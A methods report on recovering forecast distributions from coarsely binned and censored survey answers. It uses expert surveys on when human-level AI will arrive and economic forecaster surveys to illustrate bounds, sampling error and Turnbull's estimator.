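# Recovering Forecast Distributions from Coarsely Binned and Censored Survey Answers

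## What a binned or open-ended forecast records

Most researchers who survey forecasters collect only a category, such as "20 to 50 years" or "more than 50 years", or a few stated probabilities. An analyst then uses these answers to reconstruct a curve that gives the probability of an event by every possible date. Economists have done this for decades with surveys on inflation and growth. The same task arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers have asked since 1972 when machines will match human abilities and have changed the answer format almost every time. Any reconstruction goes beyond the answers, so an analyst has to know how much the answers themselves record.

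An answer of "more than 50 years" records only a lower bound on the expected date. In 2006, an informal poll at AI@50, a conference on artificial intelligence, asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *AI@50 Survey* (2014), by the research group AI Impacts, reports that 41% of respondents chose "More than 50 years" and another 41% chose "Never". An analyst can infer that the "More than 50 years" group expected a date after 2056, but not whether they had 2060 or 2500 in mind. At most 18% of respondents expected success within 50 years.

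Nobody knows how many people took the poll, either, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that many of them were probably college students. A better sample would fix both problems, but the answer "more than 50 years" would still be vague.

### The basic terms

A *bin* is one of the ranges on the answer sheet, such as "20 to 50 years". An *open-ended bin* has no limit on one side. In a question about dates, only the far end can be open, because the near end is today. Questions about inflation or growth usually have an open bin at each end. *Extending the Procedure of Engelberg et al. (2009)* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2021) describes this as standard practice.

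Analysts want the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), written F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by time t. Suppose one person thinks an event is 10% likely within 10 years, 50% likely within 30 years and 80% likely within 100 years. Then F(10) = 0.10, F(30) = 0.50 and F(100) = 0.80. A *quantile* is the time by which F reaches a given probability. This person's 10% quantile is 10 years, and their 50% quantile, or *median*, is 30 years. F never decreases over time, but it need not reach 1. If the same person believes there is a 15% chance that the event will never happen, F levels off at 0.85 and no 90% quantile exists.

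Two further terms come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death, a relapse or a breakdown. The manual for *The RELIABILITY Procedure*, part of the SAS statistics package, explains them using machine lifetimes. If a machine is still running at the end of a test, the engineer knows only that its lifetime exceeds the length of the test, and the lifetime is *right censored*. If inspectors know only that a machine failed between two visits, its lifetime is *interval censored*. *Bayesian Inference of the Weibull Model Based on Interval-Censored Survival Data* notes that right censoring is a special case of interval censoring in which the interval has no upper end. A respondent who ticks "20 to 50 years" therefore supplies an interval-censored date, and one who ticks "more than 50 years" supplies a date that is right censored at 50. The SAS manual uses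 the term *grouped data* when all the units share the same interval limits, as all the respondents to a survey with fixed bins do.

The borrowed vocabulary fits surveys well, except that a respondent who ticks "20 to 50 years" may never have had a definite year in mind, whereas a machine that broke down between two inspections did so at a definite moment. An analyst who treats the tick as a hidden year is therefore making an assumption. The bin limits can also be ambiguous. Becker and colleagues point out that many surveys do not specify which of two neighbouring bins includes their shared limit, so someone who expects an event in exactly 20 years could tick "10 to 20" or "20 to 50".

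### Three kinds of answer

The AI@50 participants each picked one bin and attached no probability to it. Such a *point prediction*, whether a bin or a single year, doesn't show whether it is the person's most likely outcome, their median or some other feature of their beliefs. Someone who gives a 30% chance to "within 10 years", 10% to "10 to 20", 20% to "20 to 50" and 40% to "more than 50" could honestly pick either of the last two bins. "More than 50 years" is the most likely bin, but the median lies in "20 to 50", because the probabilities add up to 40% by year 20 and 60% by year 50.

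Some surveys ask respondents to spread probability over the bins. The best-known example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly U.S. survey of economic forecasters that has run since 1968. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, illustrate the format with a forecast of growth in gross national product: 10 chances in 100 that growth will fall between 8.0 and 8.9 percent, 40 for 9.0 to 9.9, 35 for 10.0 to 10.9 and 15 for 11.0 to 11.9. Adding these from the lowest bin up gives a probability of 0.10 that growth stays below 9 percent, 0.50 below 10, 0.85 below 11 and 1.00 below 12. Each such answer therefore gives a few points on one person's CDF, as Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) observe in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*.

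Surveys on AI more often ask for (year, probability) pairs. In a *fixed-years question*, respondents estimate how likely an event is within given periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In a *fixed-probabilities question*, they give the year by which they think the event has a given probability of having happened. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the second wording in a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). For each of the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and gave each respondent one of the two wordings at random (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

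Mathematically, pairs and bin probabilities record the same thing, since each supplies some points on an individual's curve. Both formats also leave an open end. If a respondent gives 70% by year 50, the other 30% covers later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. The survey doesn't show where that 30% falls, just as the AI@50 poll doesn't show where its 41% falls. Economic surveys have the same problem. Bassetti and colleagues report that before the SPF changed its bins in 1992, the share of forecasters who put some probability into an open bin reached 70 percent in some surveys on output growth and 90 percent in some on inflation. Since then it has averaged about 20 percent.

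### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

The *spread of predictions* is how much point predictions differ between respondents. An *individual distribution* is one respondent's own set of probabilities over all possible dates. Surveys that collect a single bin per person yield only the spread, which does not show how unsure each expert is. Experts can disagree sharply while each is nearly certain, or agree closely while each is very unsure. Economists long treated the spread of inflation forecasts as a sign of uncertainty, but Zarnowitz and Lambros objected that it measures a lack of consensus, whereas uncertainty concerns how widely each forecaster's own probabilities are scattered.

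Two hypothetical groups of five people predict when a technology will arrive. In each group, the five predictions are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years from now. Members of the confident group are each sure of their date to within two years, while members of the doubtful group each spread their probability evenly over the 20 years on either side of theirs. A survey that collects one date per person would record identical data from the two groups, even though they disagree about how likely the technology is to arrive within 15 years. All five confident people put that probability at zero. In the doubtful group, the person who predicted 20 years puts it at 37.5%, the person who predicted 30 puts it at 12.5%, and the rest put it at zero, for an average of 10%. This difference would matter to someone who must prepare for an early arrival.

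The difference can be put into a formula. Pool a group by averaging its members' distributions, and the variance of the pooled distribution splits into two parts, which Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calls average uncertainty and disagreement:

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + average squared distance of the individual means from the group mean

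The disagreement term is 200 (in years squared) in both imaginary groups. The average individual variance is 4²/12, or about 1.3, in the confident group and 40²/12, or about 133, in the doubtful one. Uncertainty within people is therefore less than 1% of the total variance in the confident group and 40% in the doubtful one. If each person gives only a single date, we can calculate the disagreement term but not the uncertainty within people.

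Real forecasters look more like the doubtful group. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, experts give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles on many questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute 49% of the variation in these forecasts to uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which reflects disagreement between experts. A typical expert's own middle range, which reflects that expert's uncertainty, was almost the same, 9% to 28%. The pooled distribution, which contains both sources of variation, had a wider middle range, from 7.3% to 34.6%. The exact split between the two sources depends on a curve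 that Murphy and colleagues fitted to each expert's three quantiles, and they caution that this involves an assumption about the tails, but the individual ranges are wide even without the fitted curve.

An analyst also cannot use the spread of the point forecasts as a rough stand-in for individual uncertainty. In the SPF data for 1969 to 1981, Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the standard deviation of the point forecasts was generally smaller than the average standard deviation of the forecasters' own distributions, especially at short horizons. Disagreement therefore generally understated uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, found little co-movement between the two in the European Central Bank's version of the survey, which suggests that a constant correction would not work.

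### A running example, and the reasons for wanting a curve

From here on, this report compares the methods using an invented survey. One hundred respondents each tick one bin to indicate when they expect some AI milestone to arrive. The question format is typical.

| Answer | Respondents | Share up to the bin's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10 | F(10) = 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 years | 20 | F(20) = 0.30 |
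| 20 to 50 years | 30 | F(50) = 0.60 |
| More than 50 years | 40 | no upper limit |

Here F(20) = 0.30 means that 30 of the 100 respondents expect the milestone within 20 years, not that anyone considers it 30% likely by then. The answers don't show how confident any respondent is. The 40 people in the last row may include some who expect the milestone never to arrive, since the invented form, unlike the AI@50 poll, has no box for that answer.

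The three known values of F cover only three dates, and survey users usually need others. A policy analyst may care about the next 30 years, but the invented survey has no bin limit at 30 years. Many common summaries, such as the mean or the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, also require more of the curve than three points. The need is greater when an analyst wants to combine respondents. If one respondent has given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years and another has named the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, their answers can't be averaged at a common date until each has been turned into a curve.

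Comparing surveys raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, and finding out whether expectations have moved requires putting their answers on a common scale. If one survey's bins end at 10, 20 and 50 years and another's end at 5, 25 and 100, they have no date in common. Even a single long-running survey can have this problem, because its bins may change over time. The organisers of the SPF changed its inflation bins in 1985, 1992 and 2014.

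Binning discards information, which is the simpler of two problems in recovering a trustworthy curve. Forecasts in the "20 to 50 years" bin could cluster at 25 or at 45 and produce the same data. Replacing each bin with its midpoint hides this loss without recovering the information, and *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* warns that filling in missing event times in medical data can bias the results. The "more than 50 years" bin has no midpoint. The analyst must therefore assume a shape for the curve, and Bassetti and colleagues note that the resulting means and quantiles can be sensitive to that choice when bins are wide or open.

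The other problem is that the dates and ranges on the form influence what people answer. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Finer bins or a better curve fit would reduce the loss of information, but the analyst still could not tell which of those two dates the researchers believed.

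## What surveys on human-level AI have asked since 1972

In the first of these surveys, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated in 1972 how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The next survey that AI Impacts lists dates from 2005. Researchers have run more than a dozen since then, and nearly every team has devised its own definition of human-level AI and its own answer format.

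Most entries in the table below come from the people who ran the surveys, including Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts is the source for the details of two others, William Bainbridge's survey (from its page *Bainbridge Survey*) and the survey that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general rather than specialised abilities. Where the last column lists three years for one group, these are the group's median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% probability.

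| Polled | Respondents | Milestone | Answer format | "Never" allowed? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists | "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years | No such answer in the results | Rough split between 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
| 2005, Bainbridge | 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies | Knowledge and computing power to build "machines that are functionally equivalent to the human brain" | One date | Not recorded | Median 2085 |
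| 2006, AI@50 | 123 conference participants | Earliest date at which machines can "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | One bin | Yes | Within 10 years 5%; 11–25 years 2%; 26–50 years 11%; more than 50 years 41%; never 41% |
| 2009, AGI-09 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | "Passing the Turing test", and three others | Years for 10%, 50%, 90% | Yes | Turing test: 2020, 2040, 2075 |
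| 2011, Future of Humanity Institute | 35 attendees of its Winter Intelligence conference | "human-level machine intelligence" | Years for 10%, 50%, 90% | Yes | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | Machines that do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Years for 10%, 50%, 90% | Yes | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| 2016, 2022, 2023, ESPAI | 352, 738 and 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Either "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (HLMI) or "all occupations are fully automatable" (FAOL) | Either years for 10%, 50%, 90% or probabilities for three periods | No box, but the 2022 and 2023 teams kept typed answers of "never" | 50% date for HLMI: 2061, 2060, 2047. For FAOL: 2136, 2164, 2116 |
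| 2017, Walsh | 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists, 548 readers of a news site | Same as Müller and Bostrom | For each of 10%, 50%, 90%: one of six dates, "after 2100" or "never" | Yes | AI: 2035, 2061, 2109. Robotics: 2033, 2065, 2118. Readers: 2026, 2039, 2060 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 people from three AI conferences | AI Impacts lists no wording | Years for 10%, 50%, 90% | Not recorded | 2046, 2074, 2117 |
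| 2026, LEAP Wave 8 | AI experts and superforecasters | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Probability of this before 2100, then the year if it happens | The first part covers it | Experts: 80%, then a median of 2050 |

### One date or range from each person

Michie showed the answers only as a graph, with points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a rough three-way split among the last three. Two attempts to put numbers on the graph differ slightly. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Kaj Sotala's post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives 0, 1, 16, 20 and 26 people, or 63 in all. In both versions, "more than 50 years" was the most common answer, at about 40%, and four or five of the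 67 apparently gave no date. AI Impacts also reproduces a table from *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). The table appears to cover the same poll, so it is the best place to check the counts.

It is also unclear what an answer of "20" meant. A computer scientist who expected success in 30 years had no matching option and may have picked 20 as the nearest. Sotala sorts other people's predictions this way to compare them with Michie's, counting anything from 15 to 35 years as "20". AI Impacts instead reads the same answers as expecting human-level AI "by 1992", which would make 20 an upper limit and the interval 10 to 20 years.

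Bainbridge asked 26 people when many technologies would arrive, including the machine equivalent of a brain. For that item, the question was when people would know how to build such a machine, which could be before anyone built one. Few of the 26 worked on AI. AI Impacts describes the contributors to these reports as mostly experts from government, national laboratories, universities and companies.

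AI Impacts did not know how many people took part in the AI@50 poll, but Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers. These show 123 votes, cast on wireless devices during the conference. Six people chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50, 50 chose "more than 50 years", and another 50 chose "never". The audience included a group of graduate students and all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field.

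The organisers' wording also differs from the version AI Impacts quotes. Participants chose the *earliest* date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, whereas the quoted version asks when computers *will* be able to do so. A careful respondent could take "earliest" to mean the first date with any real chance of success, which might be decades before their median. If respondents read it that way, treating their answers as medians would make the group's forecast too early.

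The large share of "never" answers also depended on the milestone. On the same day, 110 participants answered a question about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and only 15 of them (14%) chose "never". Luke Muehlhauser has suggested that some participants took the question about "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, which might explain part of the difference.

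Oren Etzioni used even coarser bins in 2016. According to Walsh, Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The 80 who replied could choose the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years or never. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% (six people) chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Only those six answers put both a lower and an upper limit on the date.

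### Years for 10%, 50% and 90%

From 2009, most survey teams asked each respondent for three dates, which gives some information about individual uncertainty. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel did this at the 2009 AGI conference, using paper forms that were not anonymous. They asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test (in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation), doing the schoolwork of a third-grader, doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceeding human intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2040 for the Turing test, 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-level work. AI Impacts chose the Turing test for its own table, although it notes that some people take the test to require only an ordinary conversation. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post on the survey, reports that a significant share of the 21 participants answered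 "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence.

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, asked participants in its 2011 conference a similar question. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported the medians in the table, from the 41% of participants who replied. The survey asked participants to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and to write "never" if they believed it.

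To get answers from a wider range of people, Müller and Bostrom avoided phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with particular camps, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead. They later regretted part of their definition, because "most human professions" could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

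The four groups differed in size, outlook and willingness to reply:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two linked conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

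The overall median of 2040 thus equals that of the AGI group, which was the largest and, as Walsh notes, the most likely to expect an early arrival. The mean of the same answers is 2081 because a few respondents named dates centuries away. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from both the median and the mean. Only two of the 170 respondents answered "never" for a 10% chance and seven for a 50% chance, but 28 did for a 90% chance. If the other 142 all gave dates, counting each "never" as later than any date would move the 90% median from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers.

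Walsh reused the definition in early 2017 with larger samples. The AI group consisted of authors from two leading conferences, and the robotics group included conference authors and Fellows of a professional society. The third group consisted of readers who followed a link to the survey from an online article about a poker-playing program. Respondents first judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation. For each of the three probabilities, they then chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

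Walsh found the medians by interpolating the cumulative distribution between the two nearest dates on the form. The 90% medians, 2109 for AI researchers and 2118 for roboticists, are later than 2100, the last date offered. Interpolation can produce such a year only if the analyst first assigns a date to "after 2100", and Walsh does not state which date that was. These two medians therefore depend partly on an assumption about an open-ended bin, whereas the 50% medians of 2061 and 2065 lie between dates that respondents could choose.

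Two further surveys show that definitions can vary widely even among specialists at the same conferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. AI Impacts gives the survey's dates but not its wording. The team later published an article titled "Forecasting extreme labor displacement", which suggests that the milestone concerned jobs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about machines that could collectively perform *almost all* economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts lists 296 answers, with dates of 2039, 2059 and 2119. The paper abbreviates its milestone as HLMI, for "human-level machine intelligence", and uses the same abbreviation for the "high-level machine intelligence" of earlier surveys.

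### Random assignment in ESPAI

In ESPAI, AI Impacts randomised both the question format and the milestone. Half of the respondents answered fixed-years questions throughout the survey, and the other half answered fixed-probabilities questions. Different random subsets answered the question about tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the question about occupations, full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, Grace and colleagues analysed 1,714 HLMI answers and 774 FAOL answers.

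Under both definitions, respondents were to consider feasibility rather than adoption and to ignore work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. Respondents who received the HLMI question were also told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Those who received the FAOL question had no such instruction, but they first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

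The fixed-years questions normally asked for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI version asked about 10, 20 and 40. Grace and colleagues explain that an earlier survey used 40 by mistake and that they kept it for consistency. For the half of the HLMI sample that was asked the fixed-years question, the last known point on each person's curve is therefore at 40 years.

The 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences the year before, and 21% replied. The 2022 survey went to a random half of authors at the same two conferences, and 17% replied. The 2023 survey added four more venues, and 15% replied. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, so adding venues probably had little effect on the results.

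The form had no "never" box, but people answering the fixed-probabilities questions could type the word. Müller and Bostrom had dropped such answers, whereas Grace and colleagues kept them in 2023 and recoded them as 100,000,000 years. They removed sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, because an event cannot be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. In 2023 this affected 555 of 17,793 answers about milestones.

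The published ESPAI dates come from an averaged curve, not from the median of respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves across both formats and read off the year at which the average reached 50%. This gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Published figures for the same wave can also differ. For the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues put the HLMI date at 2061, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 2058.

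The 2047 figure is still widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites it as the main estimate from AI researchers. But the review mistakenly pairs it with Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, the ability to perform most human professions as well as a typical human. The researchers who gave the 2047 forecast were considering machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, which is much harder to achieve.

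### The two-part question of 2026

The latest survey in the table dealt with "never" differently, by asking about likelihood and timing separately. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI existed. Panellists then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would. The system had to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the institute's post defines AGI more strictly, as beating the top human performance on most such tasks.

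The median expert gave an 80% probability to the first part. For the second part, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80% for the first part, and their median year for the second was 2047.

The year 2050 is a conditional median, and it should not be read as the date by which experts think AGI is 50% likely. Write p for the probability that the event happens before 2100 and G(t) for the probability that it has happened by year t if it happens before 2100 at all. The unconditional curve up to 2100 is then

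F(t) = p × G(t)

An expert who gave exactly the median answers would have F(2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and F(2065) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and so would reach 50% between those two years. For the panel, the calculation is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other. The remaining 20% covers every case in which the panel does not recognise AGI by 2100, whether it arrives later, never arrives or arrives without a majority agreeing that it has.

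Other recent surveys provide little information about dates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a view on policy. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, but it was interested in their concerns rather than their ability to predict, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. But anyone could fill in the form for the 2026 edition, so the exercise is not a sample of AI researchers.

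### The AI Impacts table as a source

Most people compare these surveys using a list kept by AI Impacts, which runs from Michie to the 2023 ESPAI and was last updated in January 2024. It is the most complete list available and includes some surveys that are hard to find elsewhere. In one of these, an informal poll, the economist Robin Hanson asked about ten AI experts how far their subfield had come towards human abilities in the past 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way, from which AI Impacts infers that most subfields would need more than 200 years to reach human level at a constant pace. When Grace and colleagues ran a similar extrapolation on the 2023 ESPAI, the median projection was 19 years.

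The list also needs checking against the original publications. For the 100 most cited AI authors, AI Impacts gives medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all 170 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. That group's medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The columns also mix ESPAI entries, which come from averaged curves, with entries that are mostly medians of the dates people wrote down.

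AI Impacts' summary of the list contains another error, involving an open-ended bin. It gives medians in the 2050s for two of the three surveys without probabilities, but the details further down the page give 2030 to 2050 for one of the two, a 2007 survey by Bruce Klein, and "after 2056" for the other, AI@50. The median AI@50 participant had ticked "more than 50 years", which does not place the date in any decade.

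## What the answers establish without assuming a shape

When every respondent chooses from the same bins, the answers determine the CDF only at the bin edges. In the invented survey of 100 people, F(10) = 0.10, F(20) = 0.30 and F(50) = 0.60. Between two edges, F can take any path that never falls. If each tick stands for a definite year, the 30 people who ticked "20 to 50 years" may all have had a year before the 30th in mind, or none of them may have. F(30), the share of respondents who expect the milestone within 30 years, therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.60.

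### Bounds on the median, the mean and other quantiles

Similar reasoning gives bounds on the usual summaries:

| Quantity | What the 100 answers imply |
|---|---|
| 25% quantile | Between 10 and 20 years |
| Median | Between 20 and 50 years |
| 75% quantile | More than 50 years |
| 90% quantile | More than 50 years |
| Distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles | More than 30 years |
| Mean | At least 28 years, with no upper bound |

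The 90% quantile does not exist if more than 10 of the 40 people in the last bin expect that the milestone will never arrive.

To find the lowest possible mean, an analyst moves every respondent to the near edge of their bin:

0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.40 × 50 = 28 years

The mean would be highest if every respondent's date were at the far edge of their bin, but the "more than 50 years" bin has no far edge. If nobody expected the milestone more than 100 years out, the mean could be at most 60 years. If the limit were 1,000 years, the mean could be as high as 420. A single respondent who expects the milestone in 10,000 years adds 100 years to the mean.

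Real answers do include such dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw 2023 ESPAI answers on the full automation of labor. Among respondents who named the year for a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away. The mean is probably that large because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and about one such answer in 130 would produce a mean of that size. The median barely depends on how "never" is recorded. In the invented survey, it stays between 20 and 50 years whether the 40 people in the last bin meant 60 years or never.

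### Sampling error

These bounds describe the 100 people who answered. If they are a random sample from a larger profession, the shares also have sampling error. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.049 for F(50). The 95% interval is therefore about 50% to 70% for F(50), and 21% to 39% for F(20). The profession's median probably lies between 20 and 50 years too, but the interval for F(50) starts barely above 50%. With 50 respondents and the same shares, it would start at 46%, and the analyst could no longer rule out a median beyond 50 years.

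More respondents reduce sampling error but don't narrow the bins. With 10,000 respondents, the interval for F(50) would shrink to between 59% and 61%, while F(30) could still be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The formula also leaves out any bias from nonresponse, and 85% of those invited to the 2023 ESPAI didn't reply.

Loots and Coolen (2026), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, address both problems with one pair of bounds. They ask where the next respondent's date will fall, and assume only that this person is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order in which people answered carries no information. To get their widest bounds, they count the answers that must lie beyond a date and those that could, then add one unknown answer for the next respondent. In the invented survey, 40 answers must lie beyond 30 years and 70 could, so the chance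 that the 101st respondent's date is beyond 30 years is between 40/101 and 71/101, or 40% and 70%. With 10 respondents and the same shares, the range would widen to 36% to 73%.

A reader may also mistake a narrow sampling interval for agreement among experts. Earlier ESPAI publications drew a 95% interval around the average curve. Adamczewski describes this interval as radically narrower than the range containing 95% of the respondents' own curves, which would cover almost the entire plot.

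### Bounds from one person's probabilities

The arithmetic also works for a single forecaster who spreads probability over bins. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) applied it to the US SPF, whose respondents give a single figure for growth or inflation as well as bin probabilities. Since the single figure could be a forecaster's mean, median or mode (the most likely value), they calculated bounds on all three and checked whether the figure fell inside.

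A growth forecaster in Zarnowitz and Lambros put 10, 40, 35 and 15 chances in 100 on the four one-point bins from 8 to 12 percent. The mean must lie between 9.55 percent, if each bin's probability is at its lower edge, and 10.55 percent, if it is at the upper edge. The mode lies between 9 and 10 percent. The median is exactly 10 percent, because the bins below that edge hold half the probability. A single forecast of 10.4 percent could therefore be the forecaster's mean, but not the median or mode.

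The bounds on this forecaster's mean are one percentage point apart because each bin is one point wide. Clements (2008), in *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents’ forecasts*, points out that this distance does not depend on how uncertain the forecaster is. Clements repeated the exercise on surveys from 1968 to 2006, working from an earlier version of the Engelberg paper, and reached the same conclusion: when the two kinds of forecast disagree, the single figure tends to be more optimistic, with higher growth or lower inflation. For inflation forecasts made in the first quarter, optimistic disagreements outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two to one. Clements counted a disagreement only when the figure lay outside the bounds on each of the mean, median and mode. Most forecasters gave figures outside the bounds only occasionally.

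This finding about forecasters doesn't depend on any assumption about the shape of their distributions. It also weakens the case for treating a single date in an AI survey as the respondent's median, since even professionals who give both kinds of answer don't always make them match.

Bounds are less useful for measuring uncertainty. The 25% quantile of the forecaster above lies between 9 and 10 percent and the 75% quantile between 10 and 11, so the distance between them could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Rounding widens the bounds. If the forecaster rounded to 50% and the real probability of growth below 10 percent could have been 47% or 53%, the median could be anywhere between 9 and 11 percent. Bassetti and colleagues note that bounds on measures of uncertainty become harder to compute when an analyst allows for rounding, and that most researchers fit a curve instead.

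Answers to AI surveys often put no upper bound on even the median of a respondent's forecast. In the 2023 ESPAI, the respondents who gave probabilities for full automation of labor within 10, 20 and 50 years had median answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, so at least half of them put no more than 10% on the first 50 years. All an analyst learns about the 50% date of each of these people is that it is more than 50 years away, if it exists.

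### When respondents' limits differ

Some forecasts are made in people's own words instead of on a form with fixed bins. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists 65 such public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts coded "AI will not be here by 2080" as a lower limit of 2080 on the date at which the speaker thinks AI becomes more likely than not. It coded "about 2045" as both a lower and an upper limit. A claim that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gives an upper limit of 3000, although the speaker probably expected it far sooner. AI Impacts therefore treats its curve of upper limits only as a bound, and people's real 50% dates lie somewhere to the left of it.

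An analyst who has only such limits can't simply count how many answers fall below each date. If one person answers "between 2030 and 2050" and another "after 2040", the order of their dates is unclear. The standard solution comes from Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, who was working on problems such as medical follow-up, where doctors see patients at different times. Turnbull's method finds the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

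1. List all the lower and upper limits in order. Wherever a lower limit comes directly before an upper limit, the stretch between them is an *innermost interval*.
2. Give each innermost interval the same probability, or mass.
3. Divide each answer among the innermost intervals it covers, in proportion to their current masses. Add up what each interval receives and divide by the number of answers to get its new mass.
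4. Repeat step 3 until the masses stop changing.

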